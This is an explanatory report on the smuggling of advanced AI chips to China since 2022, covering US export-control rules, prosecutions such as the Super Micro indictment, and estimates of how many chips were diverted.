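# AI chip smuggling since 2022 and the case for location checks and other controls built into chips

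## Which AI chips are controlled and how they reach buyers abroad

AI chip smuggling is the movement of advanced processors to buyers whom US export controls bar from having them, most of them in China. Since the controls began in October 2022, US prosecutors have charged people with sending chips to China through third countries and pass-through companies, and some members of Congress now want a check that works after a chip leaves the country. Their bill, the Chip Security Act, would have the US Commerce Department require a way of tracking advanced AI chips sent abroad. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Whether tracking is a good idea depends on how many chips are smuggled and what the hardware can do about it.

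The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations and handles applications from companies that want to ship controlled goods. It sets a review policy in advance for each kind of shipment. Under a "presumption of denial" an applicant should expect a refusal, under a "presumption of approval" an applicant should expect approval, and under "case-by-case review" officials weigh each application on its facts.

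### Chips and clusters

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which developed from the chips that draw images in computer games. The calculations mostly involve multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the products, and a GPU does thousands of these operations at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. Nvidia, a Californian company, is the leading designer. AMD, also American, sells competing chips.

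Training a large AI model adjusts billions of numerical settings using an enormous body of text. A single GPU would take far too long, so developers split the work among thousands of GPUs in a cluster. The GPUs must keep exchanging partial results, so the cluster's speed is limited by both the chips and the links between them, which is why the first US controls were based on the speed of both.

It also means that quantity matters a good deal. A November 2026 BIS rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies applies above a threshold of combined processing power, which TechCrunch put at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Manufacturers commonly put eight such chips in a server, so the threshold is equivalent to fewer than 100 servers.

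### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

The first controls came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The agency argued that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and watch its own citizens. It added two entries to the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of goods that may need an export licence. Entry 3A090 covers the chips. Entry 4A090 covers computers, computer assemblies and computer components that contain them, so that a buyer cannot get round the first entry by ordering the chip inside a server.

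A chip fell under 3A090 in 2022 if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and a transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second, counted over all its connections to other chips except ordinary working memory. The score is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. Any shipment of a 3A090 chip to China needed a licence, and BIS set a presumption of denial for nearly all applications.

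3A090 covered only chips that met both its thresholds, for computing speed and for the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia designed the H800 for Chinese customers with the computing speed of its H100 but links slower than 600 gigabytes a second, so 3A090 did not cover it. Chinese companies could buy it lawfully for about a year.

BIS closed the opening in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the transfer-rate test altogether and kept the score, under the name "total processing performance" (TPP):

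TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length), summed over the chip

The formula for total processing performance (TPP) includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres. It covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. Paragraph (a) of the revised 3A090 covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Paragraph (b) covers chips below those thresholds that have either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as ordinary gaming cards, are exempt unless their TPP reaches 4,800.

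Nvidia then built the H20 to fall under the new thresholds, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. Nvidia could export the chip without a licence until April 2025, when the US government told the company that it needed one for the H20 as well.

The 2022 licence requirement covered China. In 2023 BIS extended it to countries in its Country Groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China), apart from a few that also appear on its lists of close partners. BIS cited the risk that chips would be diverted from those countries to China. Applications for covered countries other than China, which included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, generally had a presumption of approval.

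Under a separate provision, a seller needed a licence to send controlled chips anywhere in the world if it knew they were going to a company that was headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent was. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from setting up data centres abroad and training models there.

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were outside the 2023 zone, so a seller could usually ship a controlled chip to a buyer there without a licence if the seller knew of no Chinese parent and no forbidden use. After the controls began, all four regularly appeared among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The article attributes this to data centres there renting computing power to Chinese firms, and probably also to some diversion of the chips themselves. The Biden administration's AI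 Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a different system, but the government never enforced it. BIS did not impose licence requirements on those four countries and Brazil until its rule of November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule exempts chips for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements.

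### Export, re-export and in-country transfer

An export takes goods out of the United States, as when a company ships a server from California to Malaysia. A re-export moves them from one foreign country to another, as when the Malaysian buyer sends the server on to China. An in-country transfer changes who uses the goods, or for what, within a single foreign country. If a licensed customer in Shanghai sells its server to a firm in Beijing, for example, that sale needs its own licence even though the server never leaves China.

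Factories outside the United States make most AI chips, but US law can still control their sale between two foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule. *U.S. Drops New Export Controls*, from Berkeley Lab's export-control office, explains that a chip made abroad counts as a US-controlled item if it meets the 3A090 thresholds and is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is itself a direct product of such technology or software. Advanced chip plants everywhere depend on US tools and design software, so in practice the rule covers the leading AI chips as soon as they are made.

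The difference between export and re-export has had large commercial effects since January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but only for exports from the United States. Re-exports and in-country transfers of the same chips still face a presumption of denial. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the H200, therefore cannot simply ship it directly to a Chinese customer. The chip has to go to the United States first, where a 25% tariff applies.

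### What Nvidia may sell to China in December 2026

A chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if it has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and was on commercial sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The exporter must certify that US customers will not wait longer as a result, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. An independent US laboratory must test the chips, or a sample from each batch, before export. The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other countries.

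| Chip | What it is | Legal status for China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia data-centre chip of 2020 | Needs a licence; within the case-by-case performance limits |
| H100 | First of the Hopper generation, 2022 | Needs a licence; within the case-by-case performance limits |
| H800 | H100 with slower links, for the Chinese market | Lawful until the 2023 revision; now needs a licence |
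| H20 | Much weaker Hopper chip, for the Chinese market | Vetted buyers only, under licence; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| H200 | Hopper chip with larger, faster memory | Case-by-case licences since January 2026; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| B300 | Blackwell generation, after Hopper | Barred in practice (presumption of denial) |
| Vera Rubin | Newest generation; a Vera processor with Rubin GPUs | Barred in practice (presumption of denial) |

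An older chip can fall within the performance limits and still be hard to export. An exporter of the H800 would probably struggle because exports are capped at half of US sales, and Nvidia made the chip for China and sold almost none in the US. The H20 reached Chinese buyers under an earlier arrangement, in which the Trump administration let Nvidia sell lower-tier chips in return for a 15% commission, AP reported in March 2026.

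President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and the BIS rule followed on 15 January 2026. The US government then approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cautions against treating this as H200 revenue alone, since Nvidia gave no breakdown. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

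Part of the difficulty was that China had restricted imports of the H200 to push its companies towards domestic processors, and about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. US rules therefore allow a Chinese company to receive the H200, but for now it cannot order the chip from Nvidia. Eastland reported that the AI Overwatch Act, which is in the same defence package, would, if passed, block sales of the newer Blackwell-class chips to China by statute for at least 18 months. BIS policy currently bars those sales.

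### One server, from designer to end user

A server with eight B300 chips in a Malaysian data centre is the work of several companies. Nvidia designs the chip and a contract manufacturer, typically TSMC in Taiwan, makes it. The chips then go to a server maker such as Super Micro, which assembles machines in the United States, adding ordinary processors, memory, power supplies and network equipment. The finished product is a computer, classified under entry 4A090 or under one of the parallel ".z" entries that BIS created in 2023 for products already classified for another reason, such as their encryption functions.

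The server maker may sell directly to the company that will run the machine, or to a distributor, which holds stock and resells it to smaller customers. The export takes place when a company in this chain ships the server to Malaysia. Since the 2023 revision, the exporter has had to put the server's classification on the commercial invoice, so the importer can see that the goods are controlled.

The buyer in this example is a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. It installs the server alongside hundreds of others. The end user is its customer, perhaps an AI developer in another country, who logs in over a network, runs a training job and pays by the hour. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power in this way was a service outside its regulations.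 The November 2026 rule brings such rentals under the regulations when they provide large amounts of computing power to companies with Chinese parents.

Nvidia begins to lose track of a chip when the server maker that bought it sells the finished machine. It knows the later buyers only if they deal with it directly or if the companies in between pass on accurate names, and each additional distributor is one more company it must rely on for those names. Large cloud companies do talk to Nvidia, and owners who want technical support have a reason to identify themselves, but the owner of a diverted server has a reason to stay hidden. Nvidia told AP that it provides no service or support for such systems, which penalizes the buyer but also removes one of the usual ways a manufacturer learns where its products are. Server makers may not know much more. In the March 2026 case against a Super Micro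 executive, prosecutors alleged that the defendants had staged fake equipment to pass inventory audits.

Nvidia and BIS have both recently tried to learn more about where chips go and who uses them. On 30 November 2026, Eastland reported, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States will have to run Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia program that can show US government auditors where the chips are. As described, the requirement would not cover a server that a distributor sells to another kind of business. BIS now expects exporters to keep records of the checks that a foreign data centre makes on its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them. If the data centre cannot or will not supply this information, the exporter must resolve that red flag before shipping, according to the National Law Review.

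## What counts as diversion and what the court cases describe

Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a place or user that its authorisation does not allow. Sometimes the authorisation is a licence that names the buyer and the site. For most chips that went to Southeast Asia before November 2026, it was a general permission to ship there without a licence, which did not cover sending them on to Shenzhen.

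"Diversion" describes what happened to the chip and is not the name of a crime. US prosecutors charge people with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act (the 2018 law behind the chip rules), smuggling goods out of the country, or defrauding the government by lying to it. Some of these offences can occur without diversion, since people can conspire to smuggle chips that never leave the warehouse. A chip can also reach a forbidden user through a seller who honestly believed the paperwork.

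### Chips that reached Chinese users lawfully

Chinese companies own plenty of Nvidia hardware that was not diverted. It includes stock from before the controls, such as A100s that arrived before October 2022, and H800s and H20s that arrived while Nvidia could still sell them to China without a licence. An Nvidia server in a Beijing data centre is therefore not evidence of smuggling until somebody establishes which chips it contains and when they arrived.

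A chip's model and location do not always show whether it was diverted. Now that BIS licenses some H200s for China, two identical H200s could sit in one rack in Hangzhou, one imported lawfully from the United States and the other diverted through a third country, and only their shipping histories would distinguish them. An approved buyer that passed its H200s to an unapproved firm in the same city would also be diverting them.

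Remote access falls outside the definition of diversion. If an engineer in Shanghai rents time on a server in Malaysia, the chips stay at their authorised location. A provider that ignored the November 2026 rule on large rentals would be breaking the law, but this would not count as diversion.

Failed attempts should also be counted separately from completed diversion. The Daily Signal describes a criminal complaint against Zheng, Kelly and English, who allegedly began seeking servers for China in May 2023, naming Thai companies as the purchasers. They tried to order 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of them with chips that needed a licence for China. An order is evidence of demand and intent, but the $170 million should not be included in a total of diverted goods without evidence of delivery.

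### A Chinese-owned company in Malaysia

Chinese-owned chips in Malaysia are harder to classify. Suppose a data-centre company in Johor with a parent in Shenzhen installs 500 H100s that never leave the building. If it bought them in the summer of 2023, the purchase was ordinarily lawful, because BIS had not yet tied the licence requirement to the location of the buyer's parent. The later rules did not make those chips count as diverted.

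A purchase in 2024 is different, because by then the seller needed a licence if it knew of the parent in Shenzhen. The installation is legal if the seller had a licence, but otherwise it is diversion, because the chips have gone to a user whom the rules exclude, even though they were delivered to the place named on the invoice. A location check alone would not detect this, since the chips would be in Johor as expected.

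If the Shenzhen parent holds its stake through a local nominee, and the seller asks about ownership and gets a false answer, the seller may have broken no rule. It still makes sense to call the chips diverted, because the permission to ship them was based on a lie about who owned the buyer.

Now suppose that the owner really is Malaysian and that the Shenzhen company is its only customer, renting all 500 chips remotely for three years. The Shenzhen company gets most of the benefit of owning them. Under the 2024 rules, this remote access was lawful unless it involved some other forbidden use or user. The same chips in the same building may therefore count as diverted or not, depending on who owns the company that holds them. A definition that covered every Chinese user of a foreign data centre would mix smuggling with a trade that the US government knowingly allowed, though the narrower definition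 will not satisfy people who want to limit China's access to computing.

The rule of 16 November 2026 extended the licence requirement to Malaysia, so an official should check the Johor company's ownership before the chips leave.

### The Super Micro indictment

Court documents differ in how much they establish. A criminal complaint sets out an investigator's sworn reasons for an arrest. An indictment means that a grand jury found enough evidence to bring charges, usually after hearing only from the prosecution. Neither requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A guilty plea is an admission before a judge and convicts only the person who makes it.

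The largest case so far, which concerns the Californian server maker Super Micro Computer, has reached different stages for different defendants. A Manhattan federal court unsealed the indictment on 19 March 2026. Prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company in 1993 and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor and broker whom they call a "fixer". Each faced three counts of conspiracy: to violate the Export Control Reform Act, to smuggle goods from the United States, and to defraud the United States. The first carries up to 20 years in prison and the others up to five each.

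The fullest official summary is the Justice Department's press release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives at a Southeast Asian firm, identified in the indictment only as "Company-1", to order servers from Super Micro as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan, and they then went to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly wrote false documents and messages presenting Company-1 as the end user so that Super Micro would approve the orders internally. The servers contained B200, H100 and H200 chips, according to Nonproarchive's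 summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors put a minimum value on diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of US-assembled servers, equal to about a fifth of those purchases, allegedly went to China. They also allege that "massive quantities" went to China over the life of the scheme, so the true share may be much higher. But the figures in the press release don't support press accounts that describe $2.5 billion of diverted servers.

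The number of machines is also unclear. In the same release, an FBI official says "hundreds of servers" were diverted, while prosecutors say the defendants set out "thousands" of dummy servers to stand in for machines that were already gone.

As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's account of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang is also said to have worked with Company-1's executives to control what auditors could see, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases. The leases mattered because Company-1 apparently could not show that it had enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying.

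The dummies were non-working physical copies of Super Micro's servers, set out in warehouses that Company-1 had rented. For an audit in August 2025, the company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, a survey of the court records. Prosecutors say the real machines were in China by then.

Some of the same dummies appeared again in December 2025, when the Commerce Department carried out an end-use check, an official visit to confirm that exported goods are at their declared location. On 18 December, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and another broker preparing for the check. They unpacked the dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and put the machines back into Super Micro boxes. Prosecutors allege that during the inspection Sun answered the officer's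 questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm representing the buyer.

### What the Super Micro plea settles

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts: the three conspiracy counts from March and one of conspiring to obstruct justice. EconoTimes, which dates the plea agreement to 12 November, reports that Sun must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York, and the court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027.

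Reports of a conviction in the Super Micro case can only refer to this plea, as no jury has heard the evidence. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial was to begin in November 2026, but at a hearing in June his lawyer revealed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, a legal demand for documents. Some of the documents might help the defence, and the trial was moved to March 2027, according to Rubenfeld's (2026) report from the hearing, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*. EconoTimes wrote on 1 December that Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027, so the trial may have been delayed again. Chang has not appeared in court, and prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan.

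The guilty plea makes it reasonable to treat the scheme's existence as established, because a participant has admitted to it in court and may have to repeat the account under cross-examination. Liaw's role is still an allegation, as is much of the detail, since pleading guilty to a conspiracy does not commit a defendant to every figure and episode in the indictment.

Super Micro is not a defendant, as the company noted on the day of the charges in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (Supermicro, 2026). Its chief executive, Charles Liang, later said that the individuals had deceived the company. Liaw resigned from the board, the company ended its relationship with all three men, and the independent directors began an investigation with an outside law firm. In August the company said that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme, according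 to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The subpoena shows that prosecutors want the company's records, but not whether they suspect the company.

The charges do not name the buyers in China. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Company-1 was a Thai corporation and that the servers went to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Alibaba denies receiving them. Unless prosecutors adopt the article's account at trial, it remains a press report.

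### Janford, Gatekeeper and the cases outside the United States

In the Super Micro case, the servers left the United States openly, with a false buyer. In two Justice Department cases from late 2025, the schemes began with purchases by companies inside the country. A sale between two companies in the United States is not an export and normally needs no export licence, so the first seller may have no reason to contact BIS.

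The first of these is the Janford Realtor case of November 2025. The Justice Department alleges that four people, Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen, exported advanced GPUs to China through Malaysia and Thailand between September 2023 and November 2025. They allegedly used Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that Ho and Li owned and that prosecutors say never completed a property deal. According to Fortune's (2025) account of the indictment, members of the group found customers in China for Nvidia chips, then placed orders through Janford and a second US company. Prosecutors say two shipments carrying 400 A100s reached China and law enforcement stopped two more, one of H100 servers and one of separate H200s. The case is small compared with Super Micro, and it may be closer to what an ordinary smuggler can manage without a contact on the manufacturer's board.

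The second case is Operation Gatekeeper, which prosecutors in Houston announced in December 2025. It involves two sets of defendants. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had already pleaded guilty on 10 October to smuggling and unlawful export. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and the recipients. More than $50 million in funding came by wire from China. Because these facts rest on a guilty plea, they are firmer than anything in the Janford case, where the public record described here consists of charges.

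The Wire China reports from the court documents that a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later Hsu paid the same amount to Lenovo, the computer maker, as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards, the circuit boards on which servers carry their GPUs. The boards held 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, which works out to eight chips a board and roughly $23,000 a chip. Hsu and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three transactions, starting with 32 boards. A supplier's regulatory filings describe Fortune Global as a subsidiary of Shengda. Shengda did not respond to the magazine's questions, and Fortune Global's website went offline after the magazine sent them.

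The other two Gatekeeper defendants have been charged but not convicted. Fanyue "Tom" Gong owns a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan runs the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes straw purchasers who claimed to be buying for US customers or for countries that needed no licence. Prosecutors say the GPUs went to US warehouses, where workers replaced Nvidia's labels with ones for "SANDKYAN", a nonexistent company, and that the export papers called the goods generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly helped find people to inspect the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics firm and agreed to direct them not to mention China. When federal agents detained some of the goods, he allegedly directed discussions about a story that would get them released. Prosecutors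 reported seizing more than $50 million in Nvidia equipment and cash over the whole operation.

Constantin reported on 10 October 2026 that federal prosecutors had charged a California man, Greg Lui, the previous week with sending about $300 million of AI servers to China. If that figure is correct, the case is nearly twice the size of Hsu's.

Authorities in Taiwan and Singapore have brought cases too. Prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung indicted nine people on 24 August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips had entered China. Investigators also searched the homes of six people and, according to Tom's Hardware, raided some Super Micro offices. The company disputes that there was a raid and says it cooperated by giving police access to employees' computers and devices.

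In February 2025 Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had deceived server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, put the value of the servers at about $390 million and said that they had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, but that the authorities did not know for certain whether Malaysia was their final destination. Because the alleged crime is lying to the suppliers, prosecutors could win without proving that the servers reached China, and a conviction would not by itself be evidence that they did.

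| Case | Date | Route | Chips | Value or quantity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | Charges November 2025 | Florida, then Malaysia and Thailand, to China | A100; H100 and H200 in blocked shipments | 400 A100s allegedly delivered | Four people charged |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Announced December 2025 | US warehouses to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | H100, H200 | At least $160 million exported or attempted (Hsu) | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan charged |
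| Lui | Reported October 2026 | United States to China | Nvidia chips in AI servers | About $300 million | Charged |
| Taiwan (Keelung) | Indictment August 2026 | To China; Taiwanese prosecution | B300 | 74 of 130 servers allegedly reached China | Nine people indicted |
| Singapore | Charges February 2025 | Singapore to Malaysia; final destination uncertain | Servers believed to contain Nvidia chips | About $390 million | Three men charged with fraud |

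### The Megaspeed investigation

Public information about Megaspeed, a neocloud based in Singapore, comes from reports of an investigation rather than from a charge. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether the company had helped Chinese customers get round the controls. Megaspeed had separated from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and had since bought about $2 billion of Nvidia hardware, much of it for data centres elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Singapore's police said they were also investigating. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and Nvidia said its own inquiries had given it no reason to believe that anyone had diverted the chips.

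The suspicion covers three possibilities, and the distinctions drawn for the company in Johor apply to each. If Megaspeed's chips went on to China, that would be the plainest form of diversion, and inspectors could detect it by counting the machines, provided they could tell real servers from dummies. If the chips stayed in Southeast Asia and Megaspeed rented them to Chinese firms, the business would generally have been lawful at the time. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent were really in China, the sales after October 2023 would have needed a licence wherever the chips went, and the evidence would be in shareholder records. Even if Nvidia is right that the machines are in place, that would not settle where the parent is based.

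### What the cases share and what prosecutions cannot show

In the US cases, the seller saw a buyer with a plausible reason to want the chips, or at least a company name and address that raised no licence question. The forbidden step came later, in a different place. EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles case in which shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. Neither destination needed a licence then, so the paperwork appeared valid when the shipments left, and an official who read it at the port would have had little reason to stop them.

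The methods of concealment are also rather low-tech. The defendants allegedly used misleading boxes, stickers, leases and end-user statements, because those are what auditors and customs officers check. None of the charges described here involves tampering with the chips themselves. Money from China tended to arrive before the chips left. Hsu had his deposit two days before he paid Lenovo, and the Janford defendants allegedly received more than $3.8 million by wire.

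These cases are not a representative sample of all smuggling, because they include only schemes that investigators found and had enough evidence to charge. People who stage dummy servers under a surveillance camera are more likely to be indicted than people who don't, and a broker who works entirely outside the United States may never appear in a US court. Chang has not appeared in one, and the second broker in the warehouse appears in the charges only as "Broker-1".

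The cases are also slow to become public. Prosecutors say the Super Micro conspiracy began around October 2023, and they announced charges in March 2026. They date the start of the Janford conspiracy to September 2023 and announced charges in November 2025. Hsu's guilty plea stayed sealed for two months. The court record at the end of 2026 therefore mostly covers smuggling from 2023 to 2025 and provides little evidence of whether the trade has grown or shrunk since. More indictments in 2026 might equally reflect more smuggling, investigations that began two years earlier, or more agents.

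Adding up the dollar figures would not give a total for smuggling. Super Micro's $2.5 billion is what one customer bought, Hsu's $160 million includes attempts, and the Singapore figure covers servers whose final destination is unknown, so estimates of total volume need other evidence. The charges also reveal very little about how the chips were used in China. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors refer to customers and delivery locations there without naming the customers, so the charges don't show whether a given server went to a commercial AI developer, a reseller or the military.

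## How many chips were diverted and how far the estimates can be trusted

Prosecutors can count the chips in the schemes they catch, but any total requires a guess at how many chips they missed. Estimates by researchers and journalists, who have used several methods, range from a little over 100,000 chips to more than a million.

### The main estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a best guess in 2023 that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly a few thousand, would enter China that year (CNAS, 2023). In June 2025, the same two researchers published a much higher estimate for 2024. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China that year, with a median of about 140,000.

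Grunewald and Fist had no shipping data, so they divided smuggling into two pathways and split each into factors, such as the number of vendors selling banned chips and the number of chips each vendor sells in a year. They gave each factor a range based on press reports, then combined the pathways, weighting each by how likely they thought it was. As a rough check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips or servers. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in total, though Grunewald and Fist call this data patchy and probably unreliable.

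The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring. It based the report on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals (BNN Bloomberg, *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs*, 2025). The dollar figure was an estimate from the contracts that reporters had reviewed, according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025). A contract is better evidence than an online listing because a buyer has agreed to pay, but it doesn't prove delivery. Multiplying the figure by four would not give a reliable yearly total, since the US had just restricted the H20 and some buyers had turned to the black market as a result.

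The most detailed estimate of 2026 is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Epoch estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the speed of one H100 on 8-bit calculations, so a newer chip counts as more than one. In physical chips, the median estimate is about 466,000.

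Epoch estimated the total in two ways. The first started from alleged export cases in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounted this for allegations that might be false or overstated, then scaled it up, assuming that between 10% and 80% of diversion has been uncovered, with a median of 25%. This gave 530,000. The second, like CNAS's estimate, multiplied the number of black-market vendors in China by the sales of each. Epoch also allowed for purchases that bypass those vendors, and reached 700,000. The final figure combines the two estimates.

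Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, supply nearly nine-tenths of the listed H100-equivalents. The Super Micro figure rests mostly on an indictment, and the Megaspeed figure mostly on press reports about a company that nobody has charged. The resale estimate is also very uncertain, since Epoch's range for a single vendor's annual sales runs from about 200 chips to 12,000. Epoch acknowledges that averaging the two estimates narrows the range, which is fully justified only if their errors are independent. The estimates share some cases and press reports, so the true range is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

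There is good evidence of three smuggling deals above $100 million, but not of eight networks that each did deals that large. Reporting by The Information, a technology news site, is sometimes cited for the eight networks, but as Grunewald and Fist describe it, eight is the number of smugglers its reporters interviewed. In one case, a broker in Malaysia helped a company in eastern China order about 2,400 H100s for $120 million, set up a local shell company, and rented data-centre space to hold the chips for some weeks in case Nvidia came to inspect. Epoch's list includes two more brokers, with reported deals of $103 million and $230 million.

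The highest claim comes from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, repeat its finding from November that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by the electricity they draw, ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to 1.5 million chips if all were B200s, rated at 1,000 watts, or 2.1 million if all were H200s, rated at 700. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole servers, which also power processors, memory and fans, there would be fewer chips. The claim may also cover most of 2026, which Epoch's total does not. Even so, 1.5 million chips is above the top of Epoch's range, about 1.1 million. SemiAnalysis did not say in its November article how many chips it had counted or how they divided between generations.

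Two other estimates have less evidence to support them. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing Bloomberg, reports that US officials believe China has smuggled in more than 115,000 restricted processors, but it gives no method. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, uses a figure of 276,000 smuggled chips for 2026. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) describes this as an assumption that smugglers take 4% of the chips US companies planned to produce.

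### From dollars to chips

Court documents usually give values in dollars, and the number of chips depends on the price. For servers with eight chips each:

chips = 8 × (total value ÷ price per server)

The Super Micro indictment's figure of at least $510 million is hard to convert into a number of chips because the scheme involved H100, H200 and B200 chips, and server prices vary by model, date and place of sale.

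| Price per server | Basis | Servers | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | Average implied by taking the scheme's full $2.5 billion as 80,000 chips | 2,040 | 16,320 |
| $400,000 | The $120 million order for 2,400 H100s | 1,275 | 10,200 |
| $550,000 | Reported US price of a B300 server | 927 | 7,418 |
| $3 million | Highest reported asking price for a B300 server in China | 170 | 1,360 |

The figure of 80,000 chips is Epoch's interpretation of the case. The B300 prices come from a New York Post report, relayed by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa in *Чипове на Nvidia за $3 млн. стигат до Китай през подставени фирми*. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* values the 74 servers in the Taiwanese case at roughly $40 million, which implies a similar US price of about $540,000 each.

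The $3 million row shows the result of dividing a factory-gate value by a street price. Prosecutors appear to be valuing what Super Micro sold, so the estimate should use a price from the start of the chain, which gives roughly 7,000 to 16,000 chips. The lower end of that range is less likely because a B300 server costs more than the models in the indictment.

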